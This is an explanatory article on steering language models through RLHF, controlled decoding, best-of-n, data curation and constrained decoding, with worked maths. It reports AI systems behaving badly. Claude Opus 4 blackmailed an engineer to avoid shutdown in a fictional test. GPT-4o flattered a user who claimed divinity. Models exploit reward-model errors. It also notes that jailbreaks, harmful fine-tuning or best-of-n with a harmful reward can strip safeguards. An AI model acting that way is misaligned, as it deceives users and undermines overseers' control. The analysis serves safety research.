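# Controlled decoding and data curation as alternatives to RLHF for steering language models

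## How RLHF steers a model, and where else one can intervene

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model that predicts which answer people would choose, and then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and most leading chat models since then have been trained with some version of it. Developers can also steer a model by choosing the text it trains on (data curation), by controlling how it picks its words without changing the finished model (controlled decoding), or by blocking any output that breaks a formal rule. The support for these methods ranges from mathematical proof to a good score on a test, and the difference matters when conditions change.

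### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model is a rule that gives every possible next token a probability, given the tokens that came before. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program generates text by drawing one token from the model's probability distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Controlled decoding intervenes in this loop, while RLHF and data curation act earlier, on the weights.

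Language models are trained in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. At each position in the text, pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which starts from Llama 3.1 and adds the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

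Midtraining is a shorter stage of training on a smaller, selected dataset. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. It has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The mix deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so this stage overlaps with post-training.

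Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining but counts only the model's predictions of the answers, because the model doesn't need to predict the user's questions. RLHF comes next. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages through midtraining and an extension to longer texts took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including roughly a day and a half for midtraining. Post-training took about nine days.

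### Preference pairs, reward model, reinforcement learning

The standard RLHF method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The method starts with a model that has already been trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The developers have that model write several answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. The preference pairs then train a reward model, which is normally a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and answer instead of token probabilities. The number has a precise meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

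P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4 is neither good nor bad in itself. Training adjusts the reward model to give the answers people chose a high probability of winning.

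In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes fresh answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. This is the main difference from SFT, which pushes the model towards one given text, token by token, and never shows it what to avoid. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts x, is

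E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, y an answer that it writes, and π₀ the model as it stood before this step. The first term is expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over all answers y

The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. If a prompt has only two possible answers and training raises the probability of one from 50 to 90 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. If the starting model had given that answer only 1 per cent, raising it to 90 would produce a divergence of about 3.8, ten times as much. The penalty is therefore largest when training favours answers that the starting model would almost never have written. The number β weights the penalty against the reward, so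 a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model to gain reward. Summing over all possible answers is impractical, so training code estimates the divergence from the answers the model generates.

*Back to Basics* (2024) calls the penalty crucial because a model trained to maximise the reward alone loses coherence. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The distribution that maximises the penalised objective has a known formula, but training only approximates that distribution.

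As of late 2026, RLHF is one of several parts of post-training. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, takes a growing share of the computation. Some training now called RLHF involves no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses the term for training of this kind against a publicly available reward model.

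### Three reasons to look elsewhere

The reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is very effective at exploiting its errors. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert describes a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first score stopped carrying over to the second. A heavier KL penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and Lambert considers over-optimisation a problem that RLHF "can never fully solve".

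In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. People often prefer flattering answers, so preference data can reward support over accuracy and produce this kind of behavior.

Cost is a weaker objection to RLHF than it used to be. RLHF needs more computation, data and time than SFT, and in the years after ChatGPT, the $100,000 to $1 million needed for preference data kept many open projects from using it. An off-the-shelf reward model such as the one in *Rufus-Air* removes most of that expense. The Olmo 3 timings also show that filtering pretraining data saves nothing for anyone who must retrain from scratch to do it. RLHF is still inflexible, because a developer who wants a different balance between, say, caution and helpfulness has to repeat the training.

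The last criticism of RLHF is that its effects can be undone. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could exploit alignment techniques, judge post-training changes to be shallower than those from pretraining and note that further training can remove them. This is a limited concern when a company keeps the model on its own servers, but it may determine whether the safeguard is worth having when anyone can download the weights.

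### Other points of intervention

Everything that determines a model's output can be placed on one timeline, from the collection of text to the choice of the last token.

Developers can intervene earliest by choosing the training data. Data filtering removes selected documents, tokens or examples before the model trains on them, and curation can also add text that portrays the conduct developers want. Both can be done in pretraining, midtraining and SFT. The aim is to keep the model from acquiring some knowledge or habit, whereas RLHF would train it to suppress what it had already learned.

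One can impose rules or change how tokens are chosen while the model is running. At each step, constrained decoding forbids every token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. This is very different from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a list of written principles. Those principles shape the examples and preferences the model trains on, but a finished answer can still violate them.

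Controlled decoding steers the choice among the tokens that remain allowed, while the weights of the model being steered, here called the base model, stay frozen. One simple version, best-of-n, samples n complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Another uses a value function, which estimates the reward a half-written answer will earn once it is finished, to raise the probability of promising tokens. According to *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), RLHF adds no computation when the model runs but fixes the reward in advance, while a decoding add-on can be adjusted for each use but needs extra computation for every answer.

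Ball and Hackemann compare the points on this timeline by what an intervention at each one requires and how deeply it changes the model. Filtering pretraining data requires control of the whole pipeline and very large computing resources, and its effects are fundamental. Control at run time needs few resources and is easy to change. They rate it as superficial, which makes sense because anyone who has the weights can run the model without that control.

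These methods still overlap with RLHF. The value functions that Mudgal and colleagues train for helpfulness and summarisation get their rewards from reward models, which are trained on the same sort of human preference pairs that RLHF uses. Their objective also trades off expected reward against KL divergence, but token by token. Such a method changes where the optimisation happens but keeps the reward model's errors. Filters depend on human judgement too, because people choose the banned words or the examples that teach a classifier what to remove. Hardly any deployed system relies on a single method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes training on specially written documents, then on model conversations, then by reinforcement learning, and found that each step reduced misconduct. It is therefore worth checking what else was done to a model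 when an experiment reports that filtering or decoding "works".

### How strong an assurance, and against what change

Claims about steering come in three strengths. One is that a property is true by construction, meaning that it follows from how the procedure works, whatever the input. For example, if constrained decoding removes every token that would break a grammar, the output will always follow that grammar, although it may still be false or harmful. Proofs about optimal steering also belong here, though they depend on more conditions. Mudgal and colleagues write that their method provably samples from a solution to its objective, but this result holds for the exact value function, which a trained one only approximates. The proof also takes the reward as given, so it remains valid even if the reward model scores flattery highly and the optimal solution therefore favors flattery.

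Other claims hold with a stated probability under certain assumptions. A typical claim might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 2 per cent of answers will be harmful, provided that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. That assumption can be false even if the arithmetic is correct.

Most of what is known about RLHF and data curation comes only from observing models in tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, shows the limits of this evidence. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never have. But Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out that Claude would choose a catastrophic action in other circumstances.

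The difficulty for all three is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a method is built or tested and those in which people use it. Four kinds of shift matter for steering.

Unfamiliar inputs are requests that differ from those seen in training but aren't designed to make the model fail. Lambert reports a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow a route through city streets using compass directions, then had to navigate with "left" and "right". Before training, the model made the correct move 80.8 per cent of the time under the new wording. SFT lowered that to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent. The task had checkable answers, so the figures are evidence about reinforcement learning in general more than about learning from human preferences, but they show that a small change of wording can make a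 method fail almost completely.

Adversarial inputs come from someone searching for a failure. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. Kutasov and colleagues list increased susceptibility to jailbreaks among the faults Anthropic found in the Claude 4 models. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts is little reassurance against an attacker, who can try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work.

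Further training changes the model itself. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on examples of compliance with harmful requests may remove its refusals. This can also happen unintentionally when companies adapt released chat models to their own purposes, as many routinely do. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how hard it is to undo through further training.

A model can be put to a kind of work that its training barely covered, as happened in the blackmail results. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the safety data was ordinary chat, without the tools that a model uses when it acts as an agent. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models. Kutasov and colleagues now think that this gap in coverage, rather than a reward that encouraged misconduct, was largely responsible for the misconduct. They also tried to reduce the misconduct by choosing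 fine-tuning examples according to the scores of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This did worse than selection by a prompted language model, which itself had only cut misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. Their explanation is that the preference model was also badly calibrated outside chat. A decoding method guided by the same scores would have had the same problem.

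## What is proved about steering generation towards a reward

RLHF and controlled decoding can both aim for the distribution over answers that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. This distribution has an exact formula and is what a perfect optimiser would produce for a given reward. Most theorems about decoding methods concern how closely the methods approximate this distribution and how much computation they need.

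### The distribution that maximises the RLHF objective

For a single prompt x, the maximiser is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Exponential tilting multiplies each answer's probability under the base model π₀ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

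The proof takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Substituting this into the RLHF objective makes the π₀ terms cancel:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum only at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result statistically, with the base model as the prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and π* as the belief after updating.

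Suppose the base model gives a good answer 10 per cent of the time, good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(reward/β) is exp(2), or 7.39, for a good answer and 1 for a bad one. Z is then 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64, and the probability of a good answer rises to 0.739 / 1.64, about 45 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.45 × log(0.45 / 0.10) + 0.55 × log(0.55 / 0.90), about 0.41 with natural logarithms. The penalised objective rises from 0.10 for the base model to about 0.25. A model that always gave a good answer would have a KL divergence of 2.30 and an objective of −0.15, which is lower than the base model's.

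So more than half the answers are still bad at the optimum, even though the reward is perfect and the optimisation exact. Lowering β to 0.25 makes 86 per cent of answers good, and lowering it to 0.1 makes 99.96 per cent good. But no finite reward brings a bad answer's probability to zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, every answer keeps at least exp(−R/β) times its original probability. Ruling out an answer completely takes a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to a hard rule.

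The formula also implies that an attacker can make a harmful answer more likely by finding a prompt for which the base model favours it, even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Steering multiplies the odds between two answers by a fixed number, which depends only on β and the difference between their rewards. If β is 0.2 and the harmful answer's reward is 1 below the alternative's, steering divides the harmful answer's odds by 148. When the base model gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, steering reduces its chance to about 1 in 15,000. With a prompt for which the base model gives it 90 per cent of the time, and the same difference in reward, the chance after steering is nearly 6 per cent.

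### From whole answers to single tokens

To sample from π*, a program needs a rule for the next token. Let s be the prompt and the part of the answer written so far, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. The rule for the next token z is

π*(z | s) = π₀(z | s) × W(s + z) / W(s)

Multiplying these probabilities along a complete answer cancels every W term except the first, which is Z, and the last, which is exp(r/β) for that answer. The product is exactly the answer's probability under the tilted distribution. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the result in terms of β × log W(s), which researchers call the soft value of s.

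In the running example, suppose the answer can open with either of two tokens, A or B. The base model picks A 20 per cent of the time and gives a good answer in 40 per cent of those cases. It picks B the other 80 per cent of the time and gives a good answer in 2.5 per cent of those cases, so its overall rate of good answers is still 10 per cent. W is 3.56 after A and 1.16 after B, so the rule raises the probability of A from 20 to 43 per cent. When the rule is also applied to the later tokens, the steered model gives a good answer 83 per cent of the time after A and 16 per cent after B, so its overall rate is again 45 per cent.

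Steering token by token loses nothing if W is known. In practice W is unknown, because computing it would mean going through every possible continuation. Methods therefore have to train a network to estimate W, and they differ in what they train the network to predict.

### What the Controlled Decoding theorem covers

Mudgal and colleagues gave the name Controlled Decoding to a method that predicts something simpler. Their value function V(s) is the average reward, rather than the average exponential of the reward, that the base model would earn by finishing s. They then pose a separate optimisation problem for each next token:

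maximise λ × (E[V(s + z)] − V(s)) − KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

The expectation is over the next token z that the steered model π picks, and λ plays the part of 1/β. The bracket measures how much better the answer is likely to turn out than if the base model had picked the token. Their theorem establishes that this problem has exactly one solution,

π(z | s) = π₀(z | s) × exp(λ × V(s + z)) / (normalising sum)

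The proof uses the same cancellation as before, applied to single tokens instead of whole answers. It is sound, and it holds at every point in every answer for any reward with an upper limit. This is what "provably" means in the paper's claim that the method samples from a solution to its objective.

The solution does not generally maximise the RLHF objective. V(s + z) is the expected reward if the base model writes everything after the next token without steering, but steering actually continues to the end. Mudgal and colleagues note that their formulation is more restrictive than RLHF's, which scores and penalises whole answers.

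Controlled Decoding therefore undervalues openings that usually end badly but occasionally end very well. A soft value is never lower than the average reward, and when the variance of the reward is small, the difference is roughly that variance divided by 2β. In the running example, V is 0.4 after A and 0.025 after B. Controlled Decoding raises the probability of A to 35 per cent, compared with 43 under the optimal policy. If the second token determines the outcome, 39 per cent of answers are good, compared with 45 under the optimal policy. The KL divergence is also lower, at 0.31, so the penalised objective is only slightly below the best possible value, at 0.239 against 0.247.

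It can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two branches. The left one always earns 0.1. The right one earns 1 with probability 0.05 under the base model and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.05. As β shrinks towards zero, Controlled Decoding ends up always going left and earning 0.1, while the optimal rule goes right and then picks the path that earns 1. If the base model is equally likely to take either branch, Controlled Decoding's average reward falls from about 0.44 at β = 0.1 to 0.11 at β = 0.01, even though a smaller β puts more weight on reward. Zhou and colleagues also claim that Controlled Decoding can drift further from the base model than the optimal rule does in this case. But their limit for the optimal rule leaves out its second choice, a path with a base probability of 0.05. With that choice included, the claim holds only if the base model goes left less than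 a twentieth as often as it goes right.

### Training the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues call the network that estimates V a prefix scorer, and they describe two ways to train one.

In the simpler method, the base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from every beginning of every answer. A single score is a noisy estimate of the average, but the prediction that minimises squared error is the average, so the errors cancel with enough samples. The paper proves that each training step points in the right direction on average, and that training converges if the loss function meets several conditions. One of them, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, requires the loss to have a steep slope wherever it is well above its minimum, which prevents training from getting stuck at a poor solution. The paper does not show that a large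 neural network satisfies this condition, and even the best network of a given size may not represent V exactly.

The other way, CD-Q, trains the network on two targets. Its prediction for s should equal the average of its predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and its prediction at the end of an answer should equal the actual reward. This works with answers that another model wrote. Mudgal and colleagues prove nothing about its convergence, but they point to a modified procedure that has been proved to converge.

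Both methods are vulnerable to distribution shift. A scorer trained on the base model's text may be accurate on that text but inaccurate on the steered model's text, which differs by design. To address this, *Q♯* has the partly trained system write the beginning of an answer and the base model finish it, then adds the reward to the training data for the next round. The network learns the whole distribution of rewards rather than its average, so one network supplies the soft value for any β. Zhou and colleagues prove that the system's average shortfall from the optimum shrinks towards zero over the rounds, provided the network can represent the true reward distribution. The bound contains a term that can grow exponentially as β shrinks.

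Neither proof covers unfamiliar prompts, where the network has to generalise. Because V and W both depend on how a particular base model would finish an answer, fine-tuning that model changes what the scorer should predict.

The theorem also doesn't cover the version of Controlled Decoding that did best in the paper's experiments. This version samples several candidate blocks of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats. Mudgal and colleagues note that it isn't designed to solve the RLHF objective optimally.

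### A classifier, and a difference between two models

The idea of steering with predictions about unfinished text is older than its connection to RLHF. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a given attribute a, such as formality, and started from Bayes' rule:

P(z | s, a) ∝ P(a | s + z) × P(z | s)

The last factor is the base model's probability for the token. The other comes from a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut labelled texts off at every possible point and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 of leading to formal text. The products are 0.12 and 0.36, which become 0.25 and 0.75 when rescaled to sum to 1, so the second token is now the more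 likely one.

The method plans ahead because it predicts how the text will turn out instead of judging only the text so far. In one test, the steered model had to end a line of verse on the tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

With an exact classifier, *FUDGE* samples token by token from exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1 and a reward of log P(a | y), because averaging exp(r) over the possible endings gives P(a | s). Controlled Decoding would average log P(a | y) instead. Consider an opening that leads half the time to an answer with a 99 per cent chance of being safe, and half the time to one with a 0.01 per cent chance. Bayes' rule gives the opening about a 50 per cent chance of being safe, while averaging the logarithms gives it about 1 per cent. A developer may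 well prefer the second, more cautious estimate, but it doesn't yield the distribution that the RLHF formula prescribes.

If the attribute is strictly yes or no, exact Bayesian steering would never produce a text without it. Yang and Klein state that their system cannot fully guarantee this. The classifier is an approximation, and the system saves computation by considering only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest.

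Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dispensed with predictions about the future. They fine-tuned one small language model on text with a desirable attribute (the expert) and another on text with its opposite (the anti-expert), for example non-toxic and toxic comments. At each step they add the expert's scores for the next token to the base model's and subtract the anti-expert's, which in terms of probabilities is

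P(z | s) × [P⁺(z | s) / P⁻(z | s)]^α, normalised

A token gains weight if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength of this effect. This resembles tilting with a reward of log(P⁺/P⁻) and 1/β = α. But the program normalises at every step and looks only at the next token, so it generally does not sample whole answers from the tilted distribution. Liu and colleagues do not prove that the method is optimal. The program first discards the tokens to which the base model gives very low probability, so by construction the other two models cannot restore them.

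*FUDGE* and *DExperts* need only token probabilities from the base model, so someone without access to its weights can use both methods if the provider exposes those probabilities.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n needs no value function, because it scores only complete answers. In the running example, best-of-4 fails only if all four answers are bad, which has probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. It returns a good answer the other 34 per cent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.22.

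For years papers calculated this divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 4 is 0.64, almost three times the true figure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is easy to see where it comes from. Rank all possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw from the base model lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability. The highest of n draws then has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at position u, and the divergence of this density from the uniform one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. The calculation assumes that every point on the scale is a different answer. Real answers can have a substantial probability each and so occupy a whole stretch of the scale, and lumping points together can only reduce the divergence.

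In Beirami and colleagues' coin-toss example, two answers are equally likely and one is better. The divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. They also show that if no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is tiny for long essays and large for a question such as "What is the capital of France?". In their tests, the formula was already loose for such questions at around 20 samples.

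The running example gives these values, each computed from the formulas above:

| Steering method | Good answers | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | |
| Exact tilting, β = 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | |
| Controlled Decoding, λ = 2 | 39% | 0.31 | |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | 81% | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-64 | 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.17 |

With only two reward levels, best-of-n produces exactly the same distribution as tilting at some β, which is about 0.64 for best-of-4. With more levels, the two distributions generally differ. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three answers where the distributions differ but the trade-off between quality and divergence is almost the same. Their result also means that studies using the old formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the base model, which made it look worse than it was.

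Best-of-n also has a proven ceiling on quality. It wins at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons against a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. This is because each comparison involves n + 1 answers from the same model, and best-of-n chooses from n of them. For best-of-4 the ceiling is 80 per cent. In the running example the actual rate is 62 per cent, because so many comparisons are ties between two bad answers.

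A low KL divergence limits how much the model's general behaviour can change. Best-of-n has an even simpler limit, since it can make no answer more than n times as likely as it was. These limits help keep a safe base model safe, but they offer little protection if the base model often gives harmful answers. Best-of-n also works with any reward, so, as Beirami and colleagues point out, an attacker can use it with a reward for harmful content to jailbreak the model.

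### When the reward is wrong

The results so far assume that the reward is what people want. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) separate the true quality of an answer, which the program cannot observe, from the reward model's estimate of it. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on answers that the base model writes. This is reasonable because reward models usually train on such answers, but it gives very little weight to rare answers, which a search through many samples finds.

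Suppose we change the running example so that once in a thousand times the base model writes a bad answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 2, above the 1 it gives to good answers. This barely affects best-of-4, which still returns a good answer 34 per cent of the time. The rate peaks at about 95 per cent at n = 44. It then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to include the faulty answer, which wins whenever it appears. At n = 1,000 only 37 per cent of the returned answers are good. The average score from the reward model keeps rising as n grows.

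Exact tilting does no better. The faulty answer has a probability of 3 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.5 per cent at β = 0.1, where the exponential turns a one-point lead in reward into a factor of 22,000. The same is true of RLHF that reaches its optimum.

Huang and colleagues prove theorems that describe this pattern. They compare a method with some better way of answering, and the comparison depends on coverage, which is how likely the base model already is to write the answers that the better way would give. Their coverage number C is the average, over those answers, of the better way's probability divided by the base model's, so a higher C means worse coverage. If the better way always gives a good answer, and the base model does so 10 per cent of the time, C is 10.

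If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, best-of-n falls short of the better way by at most an amount of the order of

C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

for rewards between 0 and 1, once n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks with n, as a good answer becomes more likely to be among the samples. The second grows with n, as the errors of the reward model become more likely to decide the outcome. A matching result shows that the growth is real: for any n there are problems on which best-of-n does about as badly as the second term allows. Huang and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. They observed such a decline themselves on school mathematics problems with a small reward model.

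For any method, there are problems on which it falls short by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), however much computation it uses. With C = 16 and a typical error ε of 0.1, that shortfall is 0.1. Best-of-n can fall short by more than this. In the worst case, its shortfall shrinks only as ε to the power of two thirds, so, ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

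Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by (r − λ)/β if this is positive and by zero otherwise, where λ is here a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows linearly with the reward rather than exponentially. In the example with the faulty answer, a β of 0.102 puts the threshold at zero. Good answers then make up 98 per cent of the output and the faulty one 2 per cent, while ordinary bad answers get zero probability.

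β now controls caution and n controls only computation, so drawing more samples never pushes performance below a fixed guaranteed level. β still has to suit the reward model's accuracy, which is usually unknown. In the same example, the method returns only the faulty answer when β is below 0.001.

### The cost of sampling accurately

Even with a correct reward and exact values, sampling from the tilted distribution can take a lot of computation. The standard method is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. In the running example, this takes 4.5 draws on average, and an accepted answer has exactly the 45 per cent chance of being good given by the formula. If answers near the maximum reward are very rare, however, the number of draws can approach exp(R/β), which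 is about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce this computation and bound the resulting error. Their method applies rejection sampling to each step of generation, using estimated soft values. It only needs to sample from the base model, so it would work through an interface that hides the probabilities. The theory covers both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which produce an image or text by refining a rough version over many steps.

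One of their theorems bounds the damage from inaccurate value estimates. The measure is total variation, the largest difference that steering with estimated instead of true values can make to the probability of any event. It is at most

(e^(2B) / 2) × √(sum over steps of the mean squared error in the soft values)

where the rewards, after division by β, lie between −B and B. For rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 0.5, subtracting a constant gives B = 1. If generation takes 100 steps and the typical error at each is 0.01, the bound is 0.37, so the chance of a harmful answer could be up to 37 percentage points higher than intended. At β = 0.1, B is 5 and the bound is over 1,000, which is meaningless for a difference between probabilities. The estimates would have to be about 3,000 times as accurate to restore the earlier figure. The assurance is therefore weakest where the steering is strongest. Like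 the measure that Huang and colleagues use, this one averages errors over text from the base model.

The method's contribution is its acceptance rule. Exact rejection sampling compares each proposed step with the highest value possible for any text, so it rejects nearly everything when the current text has no prospect of reaching that value. Madhow and colleagues instead train a ceiling that depends on the text so far, and accept a step according to how close its value comes to that ceiling. Occasionally a step's value exceeds the ceiling, and the program accepts it with certainty. The method is approximate because an exact one would have favoured such a step even more.

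The user chooses a number δ that limits how often this may happen. A smaller δ raises the ceilings, which makes the samples more accurate but requires more proposals. The theorem bounds the error at each step by δ times a factor that depends on how predictable the values are from one step to the next, and the errors add up over the steps. It requires that the ceiling is never too low for any particular text, but in an appendix Madhow and colleagues relax this to a condition that a developer can check on data. The theorem applies to a finite budget, whereas most earlier guarantees for model-independent methods held only as the number of samples went to infinity.

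One test used a simple two-dimensional distribution in which the base model hit the rewarded region about once in a thousand draws. The new method needed 5.5 times as much computation as unguided sampling, while exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates needed 69 times as much. Both methods' outputs differed from the true tilted distribution because the value estimates were inaccurate. Choosing the best of three outputs removed most of this difference.

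The researchers also asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. The average reward, the share of sentences starting with the right letter, rose from 0.77 without guidance to 0.92 with it, at 1.6 times the computation. Exact rejection sampling reached the same level at 12.6 times the computation, and best-of-2 reached 0.89 at twice the computation. Since the two rejection methods used the same value estimates, their agreement supports the theorem about sampling but doesn't test whether the estimates were right.

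## What is proved about hard rules and constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can rule an answer out completely, which no finite reward can do. It can only enforce rules that a program can check, such as "the answer is valid JSON".

### From a rule to a mask

The simplest rules are regular expressions, which are patterns for text. The pattern 19[0-9][0-9], for example, matches 19 followed by any two digits. A standard procedure turns a regular expression into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads characters. The text matches if the automaton ends in a state marked as accepting. If the automaton has no move for some character, the text doesn't match.

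Models write tokens rather than characters, so the program has to work out which tokens the automaton could read from its current state. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the program masks "A", setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow. If it picks "1", every token except "A" is still possible.

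Testing every token at every step is slow, since even the small GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf's program runs the automaton over every token from every state once, before generation, and stores the tokens each state permits. During generation, it only looks up the stored tokens for the current state.

A finite automaton can't keep track of brackets that can be nested arbitrarily deep, as JSON and most programming languages require. For these formats, a developer writes a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building texts out of smaller parts, and the program uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. An opening bracket goes onto the stack, and the matching closing bracket removes it. Whether "]" may come next depends on the stack, so the program has to do some of the checking while the model generates text.

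An exact mask guarantees that finished output obeys the rule. An unfinished text is viable if some continuation would make it valid. The mask permits a token only if adding it keeps the text viable, and permits the end marker only if the text is already valid. The empty text is viable as long as the rule permits any text, and every step preserves viability, so the text must be valid when the model ends it. This proof holds for any prompt and any model probabilities.

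### Where the certainty stops

The proof covers only text that the model finishes. Most systems limit the number of tokens, and a JSON object that reaches the limit halfway is left with open brackets. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) tightens the mask so that it permits a token only if a valid ending still fits within the limit. It calculates in advance the minimum number of tokens each part of the grammar needs, then adds up the minimums for the parts still open. This works for grammars that a parser can read by looking one symbol ahead, including JSON's. It guarantees a valid ending but not a sensible one, because a model that is running out of tokens may have to close its brackets before the content is complete.

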